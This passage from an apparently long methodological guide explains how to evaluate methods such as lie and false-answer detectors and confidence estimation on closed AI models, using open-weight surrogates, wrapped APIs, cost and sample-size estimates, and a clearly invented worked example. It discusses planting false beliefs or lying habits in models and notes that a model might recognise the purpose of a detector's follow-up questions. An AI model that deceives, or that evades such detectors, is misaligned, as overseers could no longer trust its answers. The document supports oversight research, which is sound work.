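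| Llama 3.1-8B | GPT-4.1 | 70% | 42% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 81% | 43% | 63% |

The last column comes from a rule that uses no model and picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Random choice would be right about 29 per cent of the time. On the top third, Qwen matched the API models about as often as they matched one another (78 per cent). Ranking the prompts by the surrogate's confidence did not raise the match for any target, since a model can be very confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence.

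The method works mainly for questions with the answer "true", which made up more than four-fifths of the top third. A passage usually states what makes an answer "true", but "false" often depends on something the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences can't reveal. For Qwen's "false" answers, the match was 53 to 68 per cent in the top third and 44 to 52 per cent elsewhere.

The results on errors are more discouraging for an auditor. When a target answered wrongly and Qwen made the same mistake, they had the same top sentence on 66 to 80 per cent of high-support prompts. When Qwen answered correctly instead, the figure was 40 to 49 per cent, no better than on the other prompts. A surrogate can help explain a closed model's mistakes only if it makes the same ones, but people audit closed models largely to find behaviour they wouldn't have expected from the open ones.

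These results cover only answers of about one word, chosen from a short list. Chlenski and colleagues didn't test free-form text and had no log-probabilities from Claude or GPT-5. They had some from GPT-4.1, but the API's list of likely tokens often left out the less likely answer. Pairs that include GPT-4.1 therefore typically cover three-quarters of the deletions and miss those where its top answer had the highest probability.

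### Acting on a surrogate's explanation

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It proposes using cheap models to explain expensive ones, because the two can respond similarly to small changes in a prompt. In tests covering 12 models and seven tasks, explanations from a cheap model identified parts of a prompt that could be cut without hurting GPT-4o's performance. The explanations also helped identify deliberately corrupted examples.

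The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Shortening a prompt requires finding material that doesn't matter, which is easier than ranking the material that does. Anyone can also run the shortened prompt on GPT-4o and see whether it works, so a wrong explanation wastes only a few API calls. Someone who reports the explanation itself as a finding about GPT-4o has no such test.

Improvements that depend on a model's particular weaknesses transfer poorly to other models. Chlenski and colleagues ran the prompt optimiser GEPA separately for each of their models, then gave each model the prompts written for the others. On 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, accuracy averaged 1.4 points lower with these prompts than with the original prompt. A team that tunes its follow-up questions on Llama could likewise lose the benefit when it switches to Claude.

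### Model size and self-knowledge

Methods that use stated confidence, self-explanation or follow-up questions depend on a model's ability to report on itself. A small model may lack that ability, and a good method will then perform poorly when tested on it.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models explained their decisions more faithfully. Each model explained a decision by editing the input so that its own answer would change, and the explanation was faithful if the answer did change. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with model size and rose by about 12 percentage points each time the number of parameters doubled. In a second statistical model of the same data, each doubling of parameters roughly doubled the odds of a faithful explanation.

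Such a trend can't reliably convert a small model's score into a large one's unless the method is also run on a large model. Going from 8 billion parameters to a trillion takes about seven doublings. For a model that starts at 30 per cent, the first trend predicts 114 per cent, which is impossible, and the second predicts 98.

Confidence scores also improve with size, though less steadily. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* tests 80 open and closed models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on difficult exam questions. For the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, confidence scores were often little better than chance at identifying which answers were right. The 8-billion-parameter version was already competitive, and gains levelled off among the larger versions.

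Comparisons of open and closed models often mix up openness with size. *Instinct vs. Reflection* concludes that current open models still struggle to estimate their uncertainty, but the open model in its comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has only 7 billion parameters. On a set of questions about images, that model's stated confidence was off by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for the closed models. Among the 80 models, a larger open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, gave some of the most reliable confidence estimates when it reasoned first, while GPT-4.1 was about 15 points more accurate but poorly calibrated.

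Models attach inflated meanings to words such as "unlikely", and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that scale does not reliably correct this. Leading models also differ a good deal from one another. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant (2026) asked 15 of them 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable, and computed the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being right. Even among leading closed models, then, one model's confidence score is a poor guide to another's.

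### Rankings that hold and rankings that reverse

Although scores change this much, the ranking of the methods may be more stable. The study of 80 models compared three ways to measure confidence: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, a number the model states, and hedging words such as "probably", which a separate model reads and scores. Averaged over all the models, hedging did roughly 10 per cent better than the next-best method.

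Some of that lead may come from botched replies by small models. Measured by AUROC, hedging partly reversed the usual trend and worked better on smaller models. These models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of doubt, and the judge tended to rate such replies as very uncertain. Many of the replies were wrong, so the method was detecting failures that a capable closed model seldom produces. Its lead on Claude could therefore be smaller.

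Wang and Zhang found that no text-only method was best overall. They tested two open Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, the much larger open model DeepSeek-V3.2, and the closed GPT-5-mini. One likely reason the ranking of methods changed between models is that the models make different mistakes. On trivia questions in one set-up, Qwen3-4B got 48 per cent right and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 89 per cent. With 500 questions, that leaves about 260 wrong answers to detect on the small model and 55 on the large one. The 55 are probably harder to spot, and an AUROC based on so few errors is less precise.

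Other comparisons give mixed results. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) tested methods on models that mark students' work and ranked the methods partly by how steady their scores stay as the number of samples grows. That ranking depended strongly on the model, and the paper recommends repeating the check for each new one. The top methods changed less in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026). Three methods, two of which score how closely sampled answers resemble one another, ranked near the top whether or not the models reasoned before answering, though the fourth method in the leading group differed.

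A ranking of methods is most likely to carry over to closed models when the gap between the methods is wide and holds on several unrelated open models. Even within one contest, which of EleutherAI's two lie detectors did better varied by model and dataset.

Readers also have to check which models a paper calls closed. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) groups DeepSeek-V3-0324 with GPT-4.1 as closed, although DeepSeek-V3-0324's weights are public. As with the hosted Llamas, a result on such a model may show only that a method works through an API.

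### Open models with a trillion parameters

Researchers who need open weights don't have to settle for a small model. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, and the newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Its scores put some familiar models in an unfamiliar order:

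| Model | Weights | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Closed | 129 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 138 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 141 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 153 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 158 |

Chlenski and colleagues used two GPT models as closed targets, both much weaker than the best open models of 2026. Their results cover small open models used as surrogates for middling closed ones. Nobody has published the same measurements with a trillion-parameter surrogate and a current closed target.

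How far open models lag behind closed ones varies with the task. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months. Its page *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, adds that the standard tests run coding tasks in a simple loop rather than in the tools that developers train their models to use, such as Claude Code. An open model that equals Claude on the index may therefore behave differently in the product people use.

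Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score about the same on the index, within a wide margin of error, so the lie-detection team could run its detector on both. If the detector did much worse on Claude, a difference in general ability would be an unlikely explanation, and the team could look at training or the software around the model. Comparing Claude with Llama 3.1-8B wouldn't support that inference, because those two models also differ in ability.

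Large open models take a lot of hardware to run. At four bits per weight, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, so the weights alone need seven graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. Chlenski and colleagues had one such card for each run. A team can rent Kimi from a hosting company instead, but then it usually can't train a probe for comparison.

### What equal capability leaves unmatched

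Post-training, the stage that turns a text-continuation model into an assistant, has a large effect on how models answer. When Chlenski and colleagues gave BoolQ questions to Qwen models without post-training, the median log-odds stayed near zero at every size up to 32 billion parameters. In the post-trained versions, the log-odds for true and false questions moved further apart as the models grew. Most of what they measured as prediction fidelity therefore comes from post-training. In the study of 80 models, post-trained Qwen3 models were also better calibrated than the base versions and better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

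Those experiments compare Qwen with and without its own post-training, so they can show that post-training matters, but not what Anthropic's post-training does. Developers may train a model to admit mistakes, to stand by an answer when challenged, or to decline questions about its own reasoning. Any of these would change its replies to the lie detector's follow-up questions, possibly without changing its score on a capabilities index.

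Researchers can partly match a closed model's reasoning by switching reasoning on in an open model. In the study of 80 models, reasoning improved calibration considerably and reduced the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20 per cent. Qwen3-4B with reasoning gave confidence estimates at least as good as GPT-4.1's. A detector tuned on an open model that answers immediately may therefore receive quite different replies from a closed model that always reasons first. With an open reasoning model, researchers can also read the chain of thought and check whether the model has worked out the purpose of the follow-up questions. With Claude, they would have only a summary and couldn't tell whether it had done so.

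Closed models may also have hidden system prompts and filters, and a system prompt's effect on one model is hard to reproduce on another. Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt on all eleven models and recorded how each model's log-odds shifted on each question. On average, one model's shifts explained only 9 per cent of the variation in another's. The figure was about the same for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, even though they come from the same company and gave very similar answers. Copying Claude's published system prompt into Kimi therefore probably wouldn't affect Kimi the way it affects Claude.

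## How to design an evaluation for a closed model

Suppose the lie-detection team builds a simpler product, a detector of false answers for people who use GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's API. The detector and all its results are invented. When Astra answers a customer's question, the detector sends Astra the same question ten more times, each in a new conversation. A small judge model on the customer's computer counts how many of the ten replies agree with the original answer, and the detector warns the customer if too few do.

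A team can do most of the development on open models, where calls are cheap and it can inspect the model's internals. It can then spend its API budget on one test of the finished method on the closed model.

### State the claim

The team starts with the testable claim that, on short factual questions, the detector distinguishes Astra's true answers from its false ones more accurately than a simple baseline that makes the same number of calls. The baseline shows Astra its own answer ten times, asks each time whether it is correct, and counts the yeses. The team also decides that a lead of less than five percentage points wouldn't justify using the detector, because it requires customers to install a judge model, while the baseline needs no extra software.

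The user in this claim is an API customer, who can't access Astra's activations, so the team doesn't need to compare its method with a probe on them. Chlenski and colleagues recommend a "principle of least privilege", under which a comparison of two models should require no more access to the target than is needed to support the claim. For this claim, the team needs only Astra's text and the true answers. If it also claimed that agreement among the replies matches Astra's hidden probabilities, it would need log-probabilities to show this.

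### Check every input against the documentation

Next, the team lists everything that the detector and the test require and looks up each item. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra settles most of them:

| Item | Needed for | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions in new conversations | The detector | Available |
| Temperature | Nothing, if the default gives varied replies | Not mentioned; GPT-5 models reject it |
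| Reasoning switched off | Nothing, though it would save money | Not available |
| Batch processing | A cheaper test | Available at half price |
| Fine-tuning | Planted behaviours | Not available |
| A dated version | Repeating the test later | One undated name, "gpt-6-astra" |

The entry on temperature comes from an error message that a developer posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that settings vary between models, so general documentation isn't enough to establish what a particular model supports.

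The team should therefore send a test request for each setting it relies on and check the response, because a setting can fail without returning an error. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user found that one form of request to GPT-5.1 for log-probabilities returned a success status but no log-probabilities.

### Make an open model return only what the API returns

The team then writes a small program, called a wrapper, that sits between the detector and an open model. The detector sends its requests to the wrapper in the same format as it would to OpenAI. The wrapper does the following:

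- It rejects any request for log-probabilities, prefill or a chosen temperature.
- It lets the model reason before each reply, then deletes the reasoning.
- It adds a system prompt that the people tuning the detector haven't seen.
- It replaces a small share of replies with refusals.
- It counts calls and tokens, and stops when the detector has used up its allowance for a question.

The team has to guess some of the wrapper's settings, because OpenAI doesn't publish everything it adds around Astra. The team can run the wrapper with several system prompts and refusal rates to find out whether the detector's results depend on those guesses.

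Anyone tuning the detector must query the model only through the wrapper, so that the model's hidden probabilities can't influence their choice of prompts. If the team wants to save activations for a later comparison, someone who isn't tuning the detector should keep them.

The query budget depends on who tunes the detector. If each customer has to tune it on their own questions, the tuning calls count toward the budget and the wrapper should limit them too. If the team ships fixed settings, the team can tune the detector once with as many local calls as it likes, and only the ten calls per answer have to match what the closed model would allow. Free tuning is then an advantage of open models, since 200,000 tuning calls would cost about $6,600 on Astra at the prices worked out below.

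### Add a simple baseline and a white-box reference

The team's main baseline is to ask Astra whether its answer is correct. They also include a cheaper baseline, which is to ask Astra once for a confidence score, because customers may not want to pay for ten calls.

Methods that take the same number of samples can still use different numbers of tokens, because some produce longer replies. Niu and colleagues therefore matched the number of tokens that each method generates. On an open model, about 6,300 tokens per text allowed 10 samples with SaMIA, which generates long continuations, 30 with SimMIA and 20 with their own method, WPMIA. At that number of tokens, the AUROC was 0.513 for SaMIA, 0.700 for SimMIA and 0.813 for WPMIA. The team can do the same by giving the rival method extra calls if its replies are shorter than the detector's.

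The team also trains a probe on the open models to recognise false answers, as a white-box reference for the detector. The probe needs the same labelled examples and a similar amount of tuning as the detector, because a weak probe would make the detector look better than it is.

### Repeat on other models, then fix the method

A detector tuned on one model may rely on patterns specific to that model. The team therefore tunes on Qwen3-4B and checks the result on Qwen3-30B, from the same family, and gpt-oss-120b, from the target's developer. It also runs the detector on Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, through a hosting company. That run has no white-box reference, but it tests whether the detector still works on an open model that makes fewer and less obvious mistakes.

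If the detector beats the rival only on the 4-billion-parameter model, the team can stop and save the API budget. Otherwise, it writes down the exact prompts, the number of samples, the judge model, the threshold for a warning, the rules for marking answers and the main comparison, and saves the document with a date. If the team changes any of these later, it needs new questions for the closed-model test.

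A threshold of six agreeing replies out of ten may work well on Qwen but poorly on Astra, whose replies may vary less. The team can plan to report two results. The first uses the threshold from the open models and shows what a customer would get on the first day. The second uses a threshold set on about 100 questions that the team puts to Astra and doesn't use again.

The team then tests the detector on Astra and on at least one closed model from another company, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Results from one provider can't show whether the detector depends on something specific to that provider's training. If the team wants to sell only to Astra's customers, its claim doesn't require the second test, but the team can use it to learn whether the detector would still work if they switched models.

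### Where known answers come from

The test needs true and false answers that the team can tell apart without access to Astra's internals.

The simplest source is questions whose answers anyone can check, such as dates, quantities and facts in a reference book. But a capable model gets most of these right. If Astra is wrong on one question in ten, the team has to ask about 3,125 questions to get 312 false answers, which make a balanced set of 625 when combined with 313 true ones. Old questions may also have been in the training data. Astra's knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, so questions about later events avoid that problem, but Astra may reply that it doesn't know. The team could instead write a new document, such as a fictional company report, and ask about its contents. The team would then know the correct answers for certain, but the test would measure how well Astra reads, and customers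 may care more about what it recalls.

A balanced test set also makes a detector look more useful than it will be in practice. Suppose the detector catches 70 per cent of false answers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of true ones. When half of the answers are false, about 88 per cent of its warnings are correct. If only 5 per cent of a customer's answers are false, the detector correctly flags 3.5 answers in 100 and wrongly flags 9.5, so only 27 per cent of its warnings are correct. The team should report the percentage of warnings that are correct at a realistic error rate, as well as the accuracy on the test set.

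The team could also produce known falsehoods with a system prompt that tells Astra to give a wrong date for every treaty it is asked about. Astra may refuse or give the right date anyway, so someone has to check each reply. It may also behave differently when instructed to lie than when it is mistaken. If the ten new conversations contain the instruction, Astra may repeat the same wrong date every time, leaving the detector no disagreement to find. If they don't, Astra gives the right date, and the detector catches the falsehood too easily, because a real mistake would persist in new conversations. The test is still worth running with the instruction in the new conversations, and if the detector fails, the team should tell customers that it doesn't catch deliberate, consistent falsehoods.

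An evaluator can use a provider's fine-tuning service to train a false belief or a habit of lying into a private copy of the model, instead of relying on an instruction. This is the closest equivalent to planting a behaviour in an open model, but access is becoming hard to get. OpenAI closed its service to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and to those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model on 2 July. The remaining customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, although existing copies will run until OpenAI retires their base models. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that ordinary fine-tuning on example replies was already available only for versions of GPT-4.1.

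Tessl, a software company, reports on its blog that business customers can still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The post doesn't specify which models, so the team would have to ask. Even if the team gets access, the provider may reject training data that teaches a model to lie, and a fine-tuned copy of an older model isn't the product that customers use. Most teams will therefore have to test closed models mainly with questions whose answers they can check, and will find it practical to train in behaviours only on open models.

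### How many questions to ask

The detector and the rival judge the same answers. Questions on which both are right or both are wrong don't show which is better, so the sample size depends on how often exactly one of them is right. Let D be the share of questions on which that happens, and d the difference in accuracy that the team wants to be able to detect. The number of questions is

n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²)]² / d².

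The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, at which one test in 20 would report a difference between two equally good methods. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, which means that four tests in five would detect a real difference of size d. If the methods disagree on 20 per cent of the questions and the team wants to detect a difference of five points,

n = [1.96√0.20 + 0.84√(0.20 − 0.0025)]² / 0.0025 ≈ 625.

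With 625 questions and ten samples per question, the detector needs 6,250 calls. The two methods would disagree on about 125 questions. If the detector's true accuracy is five points higher, it would be right on about 78 of these and the rival on about 47. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, compares those two counts.

| Questions on which exactly one method is right | Difference to detect | Questions needed |
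|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 310 |
| 20% | 5 points | 625 |
| 40% | 5 points | 1,250 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 2,510 |
| 20% | 10 points | 155 |

A pilot of 100 questions gives a rough value for D. The team needs far fewer questions if it tests both methods on the same ones. With separate sets, it would need about 1,090 questions per method to distinguish 80 per cent accuracy from 75.

These numbers apply to each closed model separately and assume one main comparison. If a team tests its detector against ten rivals and reports the most favourable result, its chance of finding a difference that isn't there is much higher than one in 20.

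### What the test costs

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra and $50 per million output tokens, and it bills hidden reasoning as output. A call with 300 input tokens, 500 reasoning tokens and 100 reply tokens therefore costs 0.3 cents for input and 3 cents for output, or 3.3 cents in total.

| Part of the test | Calls | Cost on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ask 3,125 questions once to find enough false answers | 3,125 | $103 |
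| Detector on 625 questions | 6,250 | $206 |
| Rival on the same questions | 6,250 | $206 |
| Both methods again on 125 questions, a week later | 2,500 | $83 |
| Total | 18,125 | $598 |

Batch processing would halve the total to about $300. An OpenAI help page on token-based charges lists GPT-6 Sol at a fifth of Astra's rates. The page's price for Astra matches the API price. If its price for Sol does too, the test would cost about $120 on Sol without batch processing.

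The news site Forkast reports that the second provider's Claude Fable 5.1 launched at the same input and output rates as Astra. Output on Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens, so the test would cost about $490 if input still costs $10. Testing both providers would cost roughly $1,100 without discounts.

The estimate depends heavily on how much the model reasons. If Astra writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning per call instead of 500, its total rises from $598 to about $4,700, so the pilot should measure tokens as well as accuracy. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an 80 per cent cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna on 30 July 2026. A paper should therefore report token counts so that readers can work out the current cost.

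Rate limits are unlikely to be a problem at this scale. Charnock and colleagues warn that they can stop evaluators from collecting enough data for statistically significant results. The whole Astra test uses about 16 million tokens, and customers on the lowest tier can use a million a minute. Batch processing on that tier limits the queue to three million tokens, so the team would have to submit the test in at least six parts. The limits matter more for methods that need hundreds of thousands of calls.

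Checking the answers may well cost more than the API calls. The team can use a judge model to mark 3,125 answers against a key, but someone should mark a few hundred by hand to find out how often the judge is wrong.

### Versions and repeated runs

The evaluator should request the most specific version name the provider offers. OpenAI announced a release or update of the model behind "chat-latest" four times between 5 May and 6 August 2026. Astra has only one name, which is undated, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* also lists only one undated name for Astra's predecessor. OpenAI describes such names as a way to keep a model's behaviour consistent.

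The system around a model can change while the model's name stays the same. In February 2026, OpenAI changed the software that runs GPT-5.2 to make it about 40 per cent faster, and stated that the weights were the same. In March it corrected a fault in how GPT-5.4 processes images, without renaming the model. Researchers have often found unannounced changes behind an API, so the team should record the date and time of every call. It should also run both methods on each question within the same hour, so that a change mid-test affects them equally. The 125 questions that it repeats a week later show whether the results are stable over at least that period.

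Repeated runs also measure how much the score varies with random sampling. Niu and colleagues repeated a test on an open model with five random seeds. With ten samples per word, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the length of the texts. With 100 samples, it was 0.2 to 1.9 points. A single run with ten samples could therefore easily be two points too high.

Those figures don't include the variation from the choice of questions, which is often larger. To measure that, Chlenski and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of prompts from their own data, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score for each set. The team should do the same, drawing whole questions rather than individual replies. Treating the 6,250 replies as independent would make the margin of error far too small, because ten replies to one question mostly repeat the same information.

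### Refusals and providers' terms

Safety filters and refusals leave gaps in the data, and how the team handles them can determine the result. Suppose the detector gives a verdict on 575 of the 625 answers, and 480 of those verdicts are right. It gives no verdict on the other 50 because Astra refused too many of the repeated questions to allow a comparison. The accuracy is 83 per cent if the team leaves those answers out and 77 per cent if it counts them as failures. These figures differ by more than the five points the test is meant to detect.

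For a product, it is fairer to count cases where the detector gives no verdict as failures, since customers would get no verdict either. The team should set this rule before the test, apply it to the rival as well and publish both figures. If Astra refuses to answer some questions, the detector has nothing to judge, so the team can drop those questions and report how many there were.

It helps to know whether the model or a filter caused a refusal. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let developers request moderation scores for the input and output with each reply, and a dashboard shows blocked requests. These don't explain every refusal, but they can show whether refusals cluster on certain subjects. OpenAI also lets customers set a monthly spending cap, and requests return an error once the cap is reached. The program running the evaluation has to separate these errors from refusals, or it will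 count them as the model declining to answer.

Before starting, the team should read the provider's terms, which often restrict benchmarking or competing uses, and save a dated copy. These restrictions might cover a detector trained on thousands of Astra's replies, or a published comparison of two companies' models. Instructing a model to lie could also trigger the provider's misuse checks. Written permission removes the doubt, but the team should avoid any agreement that gives the provider control over publication. Permission is compulsory for some subjects. OpenAI, for example, requires separate approval for its cybersecurity models.

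### Compare rankings between open and closed models

Once the results are in, the team can check whether the open models predicted them. These are its invented results, as the percentage of 625 answers that each method classified correctly:

| Model | Detector | Rival | Lead | White-box probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | 68 | 9 | 81 |
| Qwen3-30B | 79 | 72 | 7 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80 | 73 | 7 | 82 |
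| Kimi K2.6 | 80 | 74 | 6 | Not run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 74 | 5 | Not possible |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 78 | 76 | 2 | Not possible |

The detector comes first on all six models, but the ranking alone is weak evidence, because with two methods a random guess would pick the winner on a closed model half the time. If the methods disagree on a fifth of the answers, each lead has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The detector's lead on Astra is therefore probably real, though it may be smaller than the five points the team wanted, and its lead on Claude may be zero.

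Subtracting one lead from another raises the margin of error to about 4.9 points. The detector's lead is clearly smaller on Claude than on Qwen3-4B, by seven points, but the four-point difference between Kimi and Claude could be chance. The table supports saying that the detector beats the rival on Astra and that results on the smallest open model overstated its advantage, but it doesn't support selling the detector to Claude's customers.

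With more methods, an evaluator can count how many pairs are in the same order on both models. Niu and colleagues published the necessary figures for five text-only methods of membership inference. All were tested on the WikiMIA-25 texts, and the scores are AUROC:

| Method | Pythia-6.9B (open) | Qwen3-8B-Base (open) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPMIA | 0.890 | 0.659 | 0.663 | 0.782 | 0.910 |
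| SimMIA, exact matches only | 0.881 | 0.632 | 0.657 | 0.757 | 0.906 |
| SimMIA | 0.888 | 0.630 | 0.605 | 0.741 | 0.833 |
| PETAL | 0.722 | 0.628 | No result | 0.671 | 0.780 |
| SaMIA | 0.578 | 0.503 | 0.626 | 0.570 | 0.657 |

All ten pairs of the five methods rank in the same order on Qwen as on Gemini and GPT-5-Chat, and five of the six pairs available for Claude rank in the same order on Qwen as on Claude. The order on Pythia matches the order on Gemini and on GPT-5-Chat for nine of the ten pairs each, and the order on Claude for four of the six. For these methods, the order on even small open models predicted the order on closed ones rather well.

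On Qwen, however, three of the methods are within half a point of one another, so their order is mostly luck. The exact-match version of SimMIA leads ordinary SimMIA by 0.2 points on Qwen and by 7.3 on GPT-5-Chat, so the results on the open model didn't show how much the choice would matter on the closed one. Which method is best also depends on the metric. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of non-members, WPMIA caught 67 per cent of members on GPT-5-Chat and the exact-match version caught 73 per cent. An evaluator should therefore choose the metric in advance, count only pairs of methods whose gap is larger than the margin of error, and report the gaps as well as the order.

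### A version for a small budget

A student or a small company can run a useful test for about $100. It needs one closed model and 155 questions, which is enough to detect a ten-point difference between two methods if they disagree on a fifth of the questions. Asking each question once and then running both methods takes 21 calls per question, or 3,255 in total. That costs about $107 on Astra and, at the rates above, about $21 on GPT-6 Sol. Finding false answers costs extra, unless the questions are hard enough that the model gets about half of them wrong. Before paying for these calls, the evaluator can develop the method on one or two open models that run on a single graphics card.

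If the detector clearly wins, the evaluator can claim that it beat the simple baseline on one named model, for one kind of question, in a particular month. The claim doesn't extend to other providers, and the accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six points either way. If neither method wins, the evaluator can't conclude that they are equally good, because a test of this size would usually miss a difference of five points.

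Using fewer questions or a cheaper closed model is a better way to save money than leaving out the rival method of asking the model if its answer was right. Without that comparison, a reader who learns that the detector is 79 per cent accurate can't tell whether asking each question ten times worked any better.

### Test again when the model changes

The result applies to the version of Astra that the team tested, and providers withdraw models quickly. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post relaying an email from OpenAI, reports that the company planned to retire a set of older models over the following three to six months. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and the new model before they switch. The team can likewise test its detector on both models while both are available.

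The 155-question test can detect a large drop, and the team can repeat it for each new release. The test needs new questions from time to time, because a later model may have learned the published ones. The team should also keep the questions, prompts and marking code on its own computers. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would retire its hosted Evals platform, so anyone with a test stored only there would have to move it.

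### What to report

Michaelov and colleagues provide a checklist for papers that make general claims about language models. One of its questions is whether each system is "clearly identified, known to be stable, and available for external validation". For a model behind an API, the answer is usually no, unless the provider guarantees that the whole system will stay the same, including its filters and the way it samples text. A paper that uses such a model then has to justify the choice. The team can do so because its claim is about a product that people use.

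For the evaluation described here, a report should include:

- the claim, the intended user and the access that user has
- every input that the method needs, in use and in tuning, with the date on which someone checked it against the API
- the exact model names, settings and dates of the runs, and for hosted open models the hosting company and number format
- how the wrapper restricted the open models, and who could see their internals
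- the source of the known answers, the share that were false and the error rate of the marking
- the rivals, with the calls and tokens that each method used
- the number of questions, the reason for that number, and margins of error based on whole questions
- refusals and missing verdicts, with the accuracy when they count as failures and when they don't
- results for every model tested, including those on which the method lost
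- anything that changed after the method was fixed
- the total cost, any permission or funding from the provider, and a date for the next test
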